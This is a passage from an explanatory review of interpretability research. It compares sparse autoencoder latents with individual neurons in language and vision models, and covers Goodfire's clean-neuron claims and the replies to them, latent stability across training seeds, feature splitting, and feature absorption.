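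The fully fixed versions are stricter controls, and they do worse on both measures in the table. With a random encoder, only about 30 percent of latents scored above 0.7 for readability. However, fixed random directions matched the trained SAE at detecting a concept, such as the sentiment of a review, from a single latent (both scored 0.70, where chance is 0.50). With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, some will match almost any concept by accident.

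The causal editing scores need similar care. The test involves learning which of a city's latents to swap with another city's in order to change one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language people speak there. Many poorly chosen latents can together produce the right change, so success doesn't show that any one of them is a natural unit. Removing a single latent, as Bricken and colleagues did, tests that latent more directly.

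Training the directions improves a dictionary, but scores for readability and concept detection barely reflect it. The 2023 comparison between latents and neurons relied mostly on readability.

### The case that the neurons were misread

In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the AI startup Goodfire challenged the belief that neurons are hopelessly tangled. Cammarata, who had helped assemble the early evidence for tangled neurons, calls the essay an informal working hypothesis.

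Much of that evidence came from InceptionV1, an early image classifier and the source of the neuron for cat faces and car fronts. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks this neuron detects a V shape they share. Another example was a circuit that Cammarata and Chris Olah found in 2019, in which a car feature seemed to be spread across several dog neurons. They thought the network stored the car feature this way so that later layers could recover it. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads the combination, and knows of no other published circuit like it.

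Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata attributes this to an architecture whose deep layers trained poorly and to weak tools for studying them. With architectural improvements that are now common, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret, even though the model size and training data stayed the same.

Cammarata then trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes. If a shortage of neurons caused single neurons to respond to unrelated things, this should have happened more in the smaller networks. Instead, their neurons covered broader concepts. For example, a neuron in a small network might respond to many kinds of car, while a larger network would have separate neurons for particular kinds.

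This is good evidence that a tangled layer can result from poor training rather than a shortage of neurons. It is less clear that the same holds for language models. An image classifier learns to sort pictures into a fixed list of categories, which gives its last layer unusually clear concepts to represent. It is also hard to see a single broader concept that covers academic citations, Korean text and the other things that the neuron in the 2023 language model responded to.

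Cammarata explains most of the remaining mixtures by recursive generalization, in which a neuron comes to detect new patterns by extending the ones it already detects. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think these patterns were unrelated.

On this account the mixtures are not arbitrary, because each new concept a neuron responds to is close to an earlier one. But a resourceful researcher can find a chain of associations between almost any two concepts after the fact. Following neurons through training reduces this risk. Cammarata did this with the hardest neurons to interpret in a retrained InceptionV1, and they came to respond to neighbouring concepts. A firmer test would predict which concept a neuron will respond to next, before the response appears. Even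 if the account is right, a strong activation of the "diy" neuron doesn't by itself reveal which concept it is responding to.

For language models, Cammarata's main evidence is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. A neuron in such a model can activate strongly in the positive or negative direction, and the audit counts these two poles separately. Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. An automated project that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 had found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable, by its most generous measure.

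These percentages depend on what the auditor counts as one job and on how weak an activation the auditor includes. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata acknowledges this and treats the percentages as a rough guide.

The audit doesn't directly reverse the 2023 result, because the two use different measures. Bricken and colleagues rated the full range of activations in a one-layer model, while Cammarata gives more weight to strong activations in a far larger one. The audit also counts poles, so a neuron with a different function at each end counts as two clean poles. Whether this method is fair depends on whether weak activations affect what the network does.

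### Measurements on a large language model

Tigges and colleagues tested this on another Alibaba model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in Goodfire's companion study of November 2026. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which many MLP layers are divided into groups of neurons called experts, and a router chooses a few experts for each token. For each token in each layer, the team kept the 320 most strongly active of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2 percent to zero. This raised the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, by 2.9 percent.

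If the original loss were 2 (in natural-log units), a 2.9 percent rise would typically reduce the probability of the correct token by about 6 percent. That is modest damage for removing so many activations, which supports concentrating on the strong ones. It doesn't show what those activations mean, however. The 2023 models with only one active neuron at a time were sparser still, and their neurons had mixed meanings.

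To investigate what neurons mean, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drove each neuron and how later parts of the model used its output. They grouped activations with similar causes and effects into modes. Most neurons had a single mode or one mode that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect, though some had several unrelated roles. They used random directions as a baseline in this part of the study.

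Whether a neuron represents one feature or two can depend on whether we define features by what activates them or by what they do. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that makes the word "John" more likely both after text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and after text about the author of the fourth Gospel. Because the inputs are unrelated but the effect is the same, the neuron represents two features under the first definition and one under the second.

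Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions of them, which they tested in three ways:

- A judge model used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire on a passage, and was right 95 percent of the time when the alternative was random text.
- A model simulated the neuron's activity token by token. For strong activations, putting the simulated values into the network repaired 73 percent of the repairable damage from removing the neuron.
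- A model wrote new text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

Random text makes the 95 percent figure easier to reach, because a description such as "sport" can distinguish a passage about tennis from a random one even if the neuron responds only to tennis. Passages on closely related subjects would be a harder test. If a neuron fires on only one passage in 1,000, a judge that is right 95 percent of the time, both when the neuron fires and when it doesn't, will raise about 50 false alarms for each correct detection. The simulation result is more informative, because the description has to reproduce part of what the neuron does for the network.

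The study finds that neurons have most of their influence when their activation is above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, and the simulation result concerns this high-activation range. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* reports that even the neurons most strongly associated with a concept consistently respond to other concepts, but that each concept tends to have its own range of activation with little overlap. The two findings may be compatible, in which case the more natural unit would be a neuron within a certain range, and researchers would again have to choose thresholds.

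### Replies to Goodfire

Reactions to Cammarata's essay varied widely. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch and thinks it makes the underlying problems no easier. It also quotes Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of the best models. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the blogger testingthewaters (2026) praises the Goodfire work but notes that nobody outside the leading laboratories can tell whether it applies to those laboratories' unpublished architectures.

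The most detailed reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the research group inneratom-ai (2026), tests the sparsity figure. The group measured how many neurons 23 open models needed on each token to keep the rise in loss within the same 2.9 percent. In four families of dense models, which use every neuron on every token, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest.

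The number of neurons per token still rose, from about 14,000 to about 286,000, because the largest model has 36 times as many neurons in total. The increase was smaller in the other families, from 1.4-fold in Granite to about sixfold in Qwen3. An explanation in terms of neurons can therefore become longer as models grow, even if every neuron is easy to interpret. The increase doesn't show that the neurons mix features together, since a more capable model may use more features at once.

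inneratom also found that the 92.2 percent figure leaves out part of Goodfire's model. Besides the experts that the router chooses, the model has a shared expert that is always on, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. With the shared expert included, their rule keeps about 18 percent of the active neurons instead of 7.8 percent. Ranking all the neurons together is more efficient, and 12 percent is then enough.

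The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are. If it sends an expert only certain kinds of token, that expert's neurons can't respond to any others. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom sorted the tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Inneratom hasn't run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

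### Whether sparsity deserves the credit

The neuron results can be read as a success for sparsity, since researchers guessed that few features are active at once, and large networks turn out to do much of their computation with a minority of their neurons. They can also be read as showing that the learned dictionary was unnecessary, because the features it was meant to separate were mostly not mixed together across neurons. These readings can both be true, because the sparsity assumption can be right even if no dictionary is needed to find the features.

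There is fairly good evidence that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) aren't needed for MLP layers. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE latents for tracing how a model produces its output. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neurons steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods. Neurons usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but better than a search for keywords or similar text. Using neurons also avoids the reconstruction error of a learned dictionary.

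But many SAEs, including those of Heap and colleagues and Korznikov and colleagues, are trained on the residual stream, which sums the outputs of many layers and has no nonlinear function to single out its axes. Readable MLP neurons help explain what goes into that sum, but they don't directly provide a short description of the total. Attention layers, which move information between words, also contribute to it.

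The case for crediting sparsity is weaker. If sparse activity makes neurons readable, they should be harder to read in models that need a larger share of them at once. Cammarata reports that dense and mixture-of-experts models look about equally clean, although the dense Gemma 3 models need 21.5 to 37.9 percent of their neurons and Goodfire's mixture-of-experts model needs only 12 percent. These figures come from different models and rough audits, so the comparison is only tentative evidence. inneratom plans a labelling study of the 90 percent claim, which could help settle the matter. The comparison and the mixed neurons in the extremely sparse 2023 models suggest that sparsity alone doesn't make a neuron readable. The nonlinear function that singles out each neuron, and an architecture that lets deep layers train well, may matter at least as much.

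Neurons also have an advantage in one of the first section's tests of naturalness, because two SAEs trained on the same network can find different features, while the network's neurons are fixed. Since this stability is by construction, a more informative test is whether separately trained networks develop the same neurons. None of the measurements in the two Goodfire studies described here tests this. Cammarata reports similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters, but two models could each have 90 percent clean poles without having any of those poles in common.

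## Whether two runs of the same method find the same features

One test of naturalness from the first section is to train the same SAE design twice on the same activations, changing only the seed, and compare the two dictionaries. Published results vary widely, partly because the teams measured agreement differently. They range from two runs sharing 30 percent of their latents to two runs having an average similarity of 0.82 out of 1.

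### Matching the latents

Latents have no fixed order, so latent 5 in one dictionary may correspond to latent 9,000 in the other. To pair them, researchers compute the cosine between every direction in one dictionary and every direction in the other, then use the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine. Another rule, which takes less computation, pairs each latent with its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary, even if several latents share a partner. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, used this rule and found that it matched nearly the same latents as the one-to-one pairing.

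Many studies count two latents as the same feature if their cosine is at least 0.7, which allows an angle of up to about 46 degrees. Unrelated directions in a plane are often that close, but in hundreds of dimensions almost all of them are nearly perpendicular. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* by randomly rotating one of two dictionaries, which kept the angles within it but destroyed any correspondence with the other. After the rotation, no latent had a match above 0.7.

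Comparing only the decoder directions ignores the encoder, which determines when each latent is active. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) uses three measures. The first is the average of each latent's best decoder cosine with a latent in the other run, and the second is the share of latents whose best decoder cosine exceeds 0.7. The third is the share of latents for which the encoder and the decoder identify the same partner, with both cosines above 0.7.

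### Why the estimates differ

Paulo and Belrose (2025) introduced the strict measure in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. For an SAE with 131,000 latents on Meta's Llama 3 8B, only 30 percent of latents had a counterpart in a run with another seed. The figure was 42 percent for an SAE with 32,768 latents on Pythia-160M. The cosine similarities formed a high and a low cluster, so the result doesn't depend heavily on the exact matching threshold.

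Further runs recovered the missing latents only slowly. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs, about 35 percent of a dictionary's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but the latent it was paired with in another run responded to short groups of characters inside longer words.

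Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) reached a more optimistic conclusion in *Position*. They paired the decoder directions one to one and averaged the absolute values of the cosines, which gave 0.82 for TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M and 0.79 on Gemma-2-2B. They also had a language model explain each latent and rate how similar the explanations of paired latents were. The ratings averaged 8.3 out of 10 for pairs with a cosine above 0.58 and 1.7 for pairs with a cosine below 0.11.

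Part of the gap between the two studies comes from comparing an average with the share of pairs that pass a threshold. If 42 percent of pairs had a cosine of 0.95 and the rest had 0.5, the average would be 0.69, although fewer than half the pairs would pass. But the difference in metrics doesn't explain the whole gap. About 83 percent of the pairs that Song and colleagues examined on Pythia-160M had a cosine above 0.58. That cutoff is lower than 0.7 and doesn't take the encoder into account, but 83 percent is still far above 42 percent.

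The SAEs also differed. Song and colleagues' Pythia-160M dictionary had 16,384 latents, half as many as the one in the earlier study. Paulo and Belrose found that agreement falls as dictionaries grow and as k, the number of active latents, rises. Song and colleagues tried six values of k between 20 and 640 and reported the one with the highest agreement, which on Pythia-160M was 20. Dictionary size alone can't explain the difference in agreement, though, because their Gemma dictionary had 65,536 latents and still scored 0.79.

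Paulo and Belrose trained on 8 billion tokens, and Song and colleagues on only 500 million. Paulo and Belrose found that longer training increases agreement, so this difference alone would favor higher agreement in their study. One team also decomposed the output of an MLP layer, while the other decomposed the residual stream. Because all of these choices differed at once, we can't tell from the two studies how much each one matters.

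The two studies also differ on which SAE design is more repeatable. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more across runs than TopK SAEs, even at similar sparsity. Song and colleagues found the reverse on Pythia-160M, where the L1 design had an average cosine similarity of only 0.47. Many of its latents rarely or never fired, so they received little or no useful training signal, and there is no reason to expect two runs to give them the same directions. For example, if 40 percent of the latents were dead and had an average cosine of 0.05, while the rest averaged 0.75, the overall average would be 0.47. A low average can therefore come from unused latents rather than from disagreement about the features the SAE uses.

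### Latents that reappear and latents that don't

Gerasimov and colleagues measured repeatability latent by latent, because a single figure for a dictionary doesn't show which latents are repeatable. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents each on the same GPT-2 activations. For every latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a match. About half the latents were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95 percent of the other runs, and about a tenth were unstable, meaning they reappeared in at most 5 percent. The average latent reappeared in roughly three quarters of runs.

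The team then compared how much the two groups contribute by removing random sets of latents from the SAE's code. The sets of unstable latents were four times as large as the sets of stable ones, because unstable latents fire less often. Removing the unstable latents still barely changed the reconstruction or GPT-2's next-token predictions, while removing the stable ones did much more damage. The word "substring" appeared in 39 percent of the explanations of unstable latents and 11 percent of those of stable latents, while "phrase" appeared in 4 percent of the explanations of unstable latents and 32 percent of those of stable latents.

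These results suggest that the dictionary features that recur across runs are also the ones that matter most to the network. But the results are averages over ordinary text, and a feature that is active on one token in a million can be important when it occurs without affecting the average loss. Rare features are also harder to reproduce. In Song and colleagues' Pythia-160M experiments, the average cosine similarity between runs was 0.51 for the rarest group of latents and 0.96 for the most common group.

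The share of latents that reappear across runs also distinguishes a trained network from an untrained one, which the readability scores in the previous section often failed to do. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, that share fell sharply, although the latents could still receive high readability scores. Stability therefore depends on something the network learned in training, and not only on the sparsity constraint.

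With more training, the share of unstable SAE latents fell at first but levelled off at about 8 percent after 10 billion tokens. The L1 design had almost none (0.3 percent, with 81 percent stable), which agrees with Paulo and Belrose. But it explained only 83 percent of the variation in the activations, compared with 89 percent for a TopK SAE of similar sparsity.

### Different directions in the same plane

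When a latent from one run has no match in a second, the second run may have missed the feature, or it may have described the same part of the activations with different directions. Suppose one dictionary has three directions in a plane, at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another has three in the same plane, at 60, 180 and 300. Every direction in the first is 60 degrees from its nearest neighbour in the second, so the best cosine similarity is 0.5 and no latents match at a threshold of 0.7.

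Yet both runs find the same plane, and either dictionary can reproduce every point in it exactly, with no more than two active latents and no negative strengths. A point one unit out at 0 degrees needs one latent from the first dictionary or two from the second (those at 60 and 300 degrees, each with strength 1). For a point at 60 degrees, the reverse is true. If the data are spread evenly around the circle, a preference for sparsity doesn't favor either dictionary, much as in the rotation argument of the first section.

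In the same example, turning the three directions by 60 degrees gives the exact opposites of the original ones. A measure based on absolute cosines, such as the one Song and colleagues used, ignores sign and would therefore give a perfect score. That score would be misleading for an SAE that allows only positive strengths, because opposite directions are then different latents.

Gerasimov and colleagues built a larger version of this case with artificial data in 32 dimensions. They placed 80 features in general directions and confined another 20 to a single plane. TopK SAEs with different seeds found the 80 features almost perfectly every time. The latents for the other 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of runs, although the plane they occupied was similar across runs.

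In GPT-2, the unstable latents also occupied a similar region across seeds. The main directions of variation among one seed's unstable latents explained another seed's unstable latents almost as well as that seed's own main directions did. A simple classifier trained to recognise unstable latents by their directions in one SAE worked nearly as well on another.

But the region is much larger than a plane. By the team's measure, unstable latents spread over the equivalent of 450 to 500 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for stable ones. A random direction has, on average, 60 percent of its squared length inside any 460-dimensional subspace, so some overlap between regions this large is inevitable. The artificial data show that shared subspaces can cause instability, and the GPT-2 results fit this explanation. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that these results don't prove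 it for every unstable latent.

Recurring latents can also be used to build a more stable dictionary. The same team pooled latents from many runs, removed near-duplicates, and initialized a new SAE with those that reappeared most often. After brief further training, the new SAE reconstructed the activations about as well as an ordinary SAE, with far fewer unstable latents. Some latents became less repeatable during this training, which suggests that directions varying between runs can still help with reconstruction.

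### Whether matched latents behave alike

Two latents with similar directions might still be active on different inputs. Lim and colleagues tested this on Pythia-70M, a smaller model, with dictionaries of 8,192 latents. They called a latent stable if it had a match in each of two other runs. The share of stable latents was 64 percent with 64 active latents per token, 56 percent with 128, and 3 percent with 256. The last figure was so low partly because few latents in those dictionaries fired regularly.

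The matched latents tended to fire on the same tokens. The median correlation between their activations was 0.90, while a latent's second-best match had a correlation of at most 0.03. This is evidence against the idea that a latent in a crowded part of the dictionary passes the threshold merely because an unrelated latent points in a similar direction.

Latents in crowded regions of a dictionary were more likely to reappear in another run than isolated ones. The best single predictor was a latent's average cosine with its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. The team had expected the opposite, since a crowded region seems to leave more freedom to choose directions. One possible reason for the result is that important subjects get many latents in every run, while isolated latents more often arise by chance from the starting weights. All the runs saw the data in the same order, so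 the study may overstate how repeatable the latents are.

Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, applied a causal test to two vision models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li removed a latent's contribution at one layer and recorded how the model's final output changed, then did the same with its partner from another run. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first change. Between 12 and 70 percent of pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size.

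A control experiment shows that decoder directions can be misleading. Li copied an SAE and shuffled the encoder weights among the copy's latents, leaving the decoder directions unchanged. Every latent still had a counterpart in the copy with a decoder cosine of 1, but none of the pairs passed because the counterparts were now active in the wrong places.

Even a pair that fires together can fail if its directions differ too much. At the layer where the latents act, Li calculates the relative error as

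error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

where c is the cosine between the directions, ρ measures how closely the two patterns of activity agree, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. If the activity is identical (r = ρ = 1) and c is 0.7, the error is 0.6. The test allows only 0.25, which in this case requires a cosine of at least 0.875. A 0.7 threshold can therefore establish that two latents are related without establishing that one can replace the other in an experiment. This formula predicted the result of the full test with at most 1.3 percent of errors on the first set of test images, so researchers can screen pairs without running the rest of the model each time.

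### From stable directions to stable codes

Nelson and colleagues proved that a stable dictionary doesn't guarantee stable codes by constructing an example. In its smallest form, the dictionary contains four directions in a plane:

a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1), c = (0.894, 0.447), d = (0.447, 0.894)

Suppose the SAE may use two latents at a time and must represent the point (1, 1). One encoder can use a and b, each with strength 1. Another can use c and d, each with strength 0.745. Both reproduce the point exactly, but they share no active latents. The construction doesn't show how often training produces such a dictionary.

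A condition from signal processing, the restricted isometry property, rules this out. It requires that

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for some small δ and every sufficiently sparse code z. In other words, combining a few directions must roughly preserve length, as it would if they were perpendicular. Now suppose two different codes with k active latents each gave the same activations. Their difference would have at most 2k active latents and a length above zero, but D would turn it into zero. If the condition holds for codes with 2k active latents and δ is below 1, this is impossible. In the example, the difference between the two codes is (1, 1, −0.745, −0.745). Its squared length is 3.1, yet the four directions cancel out completely.

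Nobody can check the full condition on a realistic dictionary, because there are about 10⁹⁶ ways to choose 40 latents from 4,096. Nelson and colleagues therefore require it only for combinations formed by merging the active latents of two inputs in the data. They prove that two SAEs that satisfy this weaker condition must have nearly the same dictionaries and codes if their reconstruction error is low and the data are varied enough, which requires, among other things, that no two latents always occur together. While formalising the proof in the proof checker Lean, they found that one of their original assumptions about variety was too weak and replaced it with a stronger one.

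Checking all pairs of inputs would still take a lot of computation, so the team uses an approximation. For each input, they take the 80 latents with the strongest responses: the 40 active ones and the 40 closest to becoming active. For each of these latents, they add up the squared cosines between its direction and the other 79, and they average the sums. The result is zero if all the directions are perpendicular and about 0.10 for random directions in 768 dimensions. For a standard TopK SAE on Pythia-160M, it was 0.183. Because this is an average, a low score doesn't rule out a few badly overlapping combinations.

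Nelson and colleagues made three changes to the standard SAE. They first allowed negative strengths, so that one latent could represent both a direction and its opposite. They then added the overlap score to the training loss as a penalty. Finally, they replaced the simple encoder with one that refines its code over five steps. The table gives the overlap between the sets of active latents in two runs, calculated as the number active in both divided by the number active in either.

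| Version of the SAE | Pythia-160M | DINOv2 | Artificial data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard TopK | 0.398 | 0.519 | 0.113 |
| Negative strengths allowed | 0.631 | 0.524 | 0.487 |
| Overlap penalty added | 0.526 | 0.585 | 0.487 |
| Five-step encoder added | 0.375 | 0.356 | 0.997 |

With 40 active latents per input, an overlap of 0.398 means that the two runs share roughly 23 of them, and 0.631 means about 31. Allowing negative strengths produced the largest gain in overlap on the language model. It also raised the average cosine between the dictionaries from 0.813 to 0.873, although the reconstruction error rose slightly, from 0.166 to 0.177.

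As intended, the penalty lowered the overlap score on Pythia-160M, from 0.183 to 0.114, which is close to the value for random directions. But the codes became less repeatable on Pythia-160M and more repeatable on DINOv2. The five-step encoder made the codes almost perfectly repeatable on artificial data but less repeatable than the standard design on both real models. Nelson and colleagues suspect that the remaining problem is mainly the difficulty of training, since the more flexible encoder also had the lowest reconstruction error.

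The artificial data suited these changes unusually well because its features had positive and negative strengths equally often, which put a standard SAE at a disadvantage. The theorem's guarantee is strongest as the reconstruction error approaches zero, and none of these SAEs is close to that on a real model. The theory identifies conditions that would make the solution unique, but the experiments don't show that SAEs on language models meet them.

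### Agreement on a wrong answer

If two runs learn different dictionaries, at most one can be the network's complete set of features, but a latent found in only one run may still be a real feature that the other missed. Song and colleagues produced this situation by using only 80 latents for 800 artificial features, so no run could learn them all. The average cosine between runs was 0.60. When they used 160 latents for 80 features, the SAEs' average cosine was 0.95 with the true features but only 0.77 between runs, because the spare latents gave each run several acceptable ways to represent the same feature.

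Runs can also agree perfectly on the wrong features. Principal component analysis finds perpendicular directions along which the data vary most, and its result doesn't depend on a random seed. Suppose a network has two equally common features that never occur together, with directions 60 degrees apart and the same range of strengths. Every run will return their sum and difference rather than the features themselves, because the features aren't perpendicular.

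A strict limit on k, the number of active latents, can have a similar effect. Song and colleagues warn that high agreement with poor reconstruction may mean that every run has found the same incomplete set of features. In their artificial data, recovery was best when k equalled the true number of active features. On Pythia-160M, agreement was highest at k = 20, the smallest value they tried, so the experiment doesn't show whether a smaller value would have scored higher or whether 20 is already too small.

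Archetypal SAEs constrain the directions further by tying each one to examples from the training data. Their designers reported better stability on vision models, but Gerasimov and colleagues could not get competitive reconstructions from them on text. Li cites later work by Brzozowski and Chung that traced their stability to how they are initialised and to the metric used to measure it.

Two runs can find the same features because they started from the same weights, even if the method does not constrain them more strongly. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a public collection trained on the Gemma 2 models, started from the same seed. They concluded that an earlier success in matching latents between neighbouring layers probably depended on this. Using different seeds removes this source of agreement, but the runs can still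 share errors caused by the sparsity constraint, dictionary size or training data they have in common.

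## What happens to features as the dictionary grows

Agreement between runs that differ only in their seed can't show whether the features depend on dictionary size, because those runs all use the same size. Features often do change as the dictionary grows, with several narrower latents replacing one broad latent. Bricken and colleagues called this feature splitting.

The clearest example in "Towards Monosemanticity" is base64, a way of writing arbitrary computer data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. A dictionary of 512 latents had one latent for base64, which seemed to be active throughout such strings. A dictionary of 4,096 had three. One responded mainly to letters and another to digits, but the third had no obvious pattern. A clue was that it responded strongly to "ICAgICAg", which decodes to six spaces, and it turned out to respond to base64 that encodes ordinary text.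 A dictionary of 16,384 had many more base64 latents.

### Narrower units or mixtures

Bricken and colleagues conjecture that the narrower latents are closer to the network's real features. On this view, an unlimited dictionary would return an idealised set of features, and a small one approximates that set with fewer, broader features. The narrower latents do have different effects on the model's predictions. In the smallest dictionary, a latent for "the" in mathematical text promotes general words such as "denominator" and "theorem". In the largest, a latent for "the" in machine learning text promotes "dataset" and "classifier", while another for "the" in abstract algebra promotes "quotient" and "subgroup".

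Alternatively, the narrower latents may be mixtures of units that the small dictionary had correctly recovered. "Base64 digit" could be "base64" plus "digit", just as "blue square" was "blue" plus "square" in the first section. A preference for sparsity would favour the mixture for the same reason.

Much of the evidence fits both accounts. Latents that split from the same parent have similar directions, but mixtures that share a component would too. The differences in their predictions don't settle the question either. The latent for base64 digits puts less weight on a digit as the next token, because the model's vocabulary would have joined two adjacent digits into one token. A separate feature for digits could have the same effect.

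Bricken and colleagues also found that latents merge as well as split when the dictionary grows, so splitting does not form a simple tree. This fits the idea of mixtures slightly better. A more direct test is to try to decompose the narrow latents.

### Are dictionaries complete, and are latents atomic?

Leask and colleagues devised one method to test whether small dictionaries are complete and another to test whether the latents of large ones are atomic, meaning they can't be divided further.

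The first method, SAE stitching, adds a latent from a large dictionary to a smaller one. If the reconstruction error falls, the latent contains information that the small dictionary lacked. If the error rises, the small dictionary already had that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice. The team applied this to eight SAEs trained on GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and to two Gemma Scope SAEs, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents. There are too many combinations to test, so they used the cosine between latent directions as a shortcut. For GPT-2, latents whose cosine with every latent in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7 tended to reduce its error when added.

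By this measure, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest GPT-2 dictionary were new. One responds to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smallest dictionary have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with it. The smaller SAE's squared error was 2.70 on inputs where this latent is inactive and 3.29 where it is active. The larger SAE's error rose half as much, from 2.23 to 2.52.

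Small dictionaries are therefore incomplete. Some of the 657 may be due more to the seed than to the size, since even two dictionaries of equal size contain many latents without a match. But the error kept falling as the dictionary grew, from 2.72 with 768 latents to 1.21 with 49,152 and 1.14 with 98,304, so no size appeared to capture everything.

This contradicts part of Bricken and colleagues' account, in which a small dictionary represents roughly the same information as a large one, but less precisely. But it doesn't rule out a fixed set of features, and *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) predicts that features found by small SAEs persist in larger ones. The other latents are a greater problem for the conjecture. When the team replaced groups of overlapping latents from a small dictionary with their counterparts from a larger one, the number of active latents fell on average.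 The larger dictionary mostly represented the same information more sparsely, and some of its latents each resembled several latents in the smaller one.

To test whether such latents can be broken into parts, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 directions in the dictionary of a GPT-2 SAE. The meta-SAE reconstructed each direction from an average of four entries in its own dictionary of 2,304. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into entries for scientists, Germany, famous people, astronomy, electricity and words beginning with E. It split a latent for rugby into entries that included sports, Ireland and words beginning with R.

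The meta-SAE explained 55 percent of the variation in the directions, whereas the best four of 2,304 random directions would explain only about 5 percent of another random direction in GPT-2's 768 dimensions. From descriptions of a latent's parts, the language model GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. The parts also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size, which supports the view that large dictionaries combine units that small ones list separately.

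This is good evidence that the latents share components, but it doesn't show that the Einstein latent is only a mixture. "Famous German scientist" also describes Max Planck, and a network that stores different facts about the two men needs some way to distinguish them. The distinguishing information may lie in the 45 percent of the variation that the meta-SAE left unexplained. A network could reasonably have a separate feature for Einstein and place it near related features because they call for similar predictions. The meta-SAE also has the same bias toward sparsity as the SAE it decomposes, so its entries aren't necessarily the natural features.

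### A feature with holes in it

The features in language models aren't known, so Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied spelling, where every word's first letter gives it a correct label. The model also needed the first letter to do its task, which was to continue a pattern of examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T".

One study trained linear probes, simple classifiers that use a direction in the activations, to detect each possible first letter of a word. It compared them with the best matching latents in Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents. No SAE did as well as the probes, even though the activations contained the information.

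One SAE had a latent that seemed to represent "starts with S". It was active on most words beginning with S but not on "short", which activated a latent of its own. The "short" latent's direction had a cosine of 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the main latent's, but its activation was about five times as large, so it added a similar amount of "starts with S" to the activations. Removing the "short" latent's contribution badly hurt the model's ability to name the first letter of "short". Removing only the part perpendicular to the probe had no significant effect.

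Chanin and colleagues use the term feature absorption for cases where a specific latent takes over part of a general latent's role, so the general latent fails to fire on some inputs that have the general feature. Absorption differs from harmless splitting, where one latent might fire on words that begin with a capital L and another on words that begin with a lowercase l. Someone who knows about both of those latents can still recover the general feature.

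The word "snake" shows why training produces such holes. Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and n the direction for "snake", both of length 1 and at right angles. The activations for the word are then s + n, and there are two exact ways to write them:

| | Directions in the dictionary | Strengths on "snake" | Active latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct account | s and n | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| Absorption | s and s + n | 0 and 1 | 1 |

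Both accounts also reproduce other words beginning with S exactly, using s alone. Since the reconstruction error is zero either way, the preference for sparsity favors the account in which the "starts with S" latent doesn't activate on "snake". Rescaling the combined direction to length 1 doesn't change this, because its strength becomes 1.414, which is still less than the correct account's L1 penalty of 2.

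Absorption, unlike a mixture such as "blue square", doesn't need an extra entry in the dictionary. Both accounts of "snake" use two entries, so an SAE with exactly as many latents as there are features can still get the features wrong. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four artificial features and four latents. The SAE recovered all four features when they were independent. But when one could occur only together with another, as "snake" can occur only with "starts with S", the latent for the general feature didn't fire when the specific feature was present.

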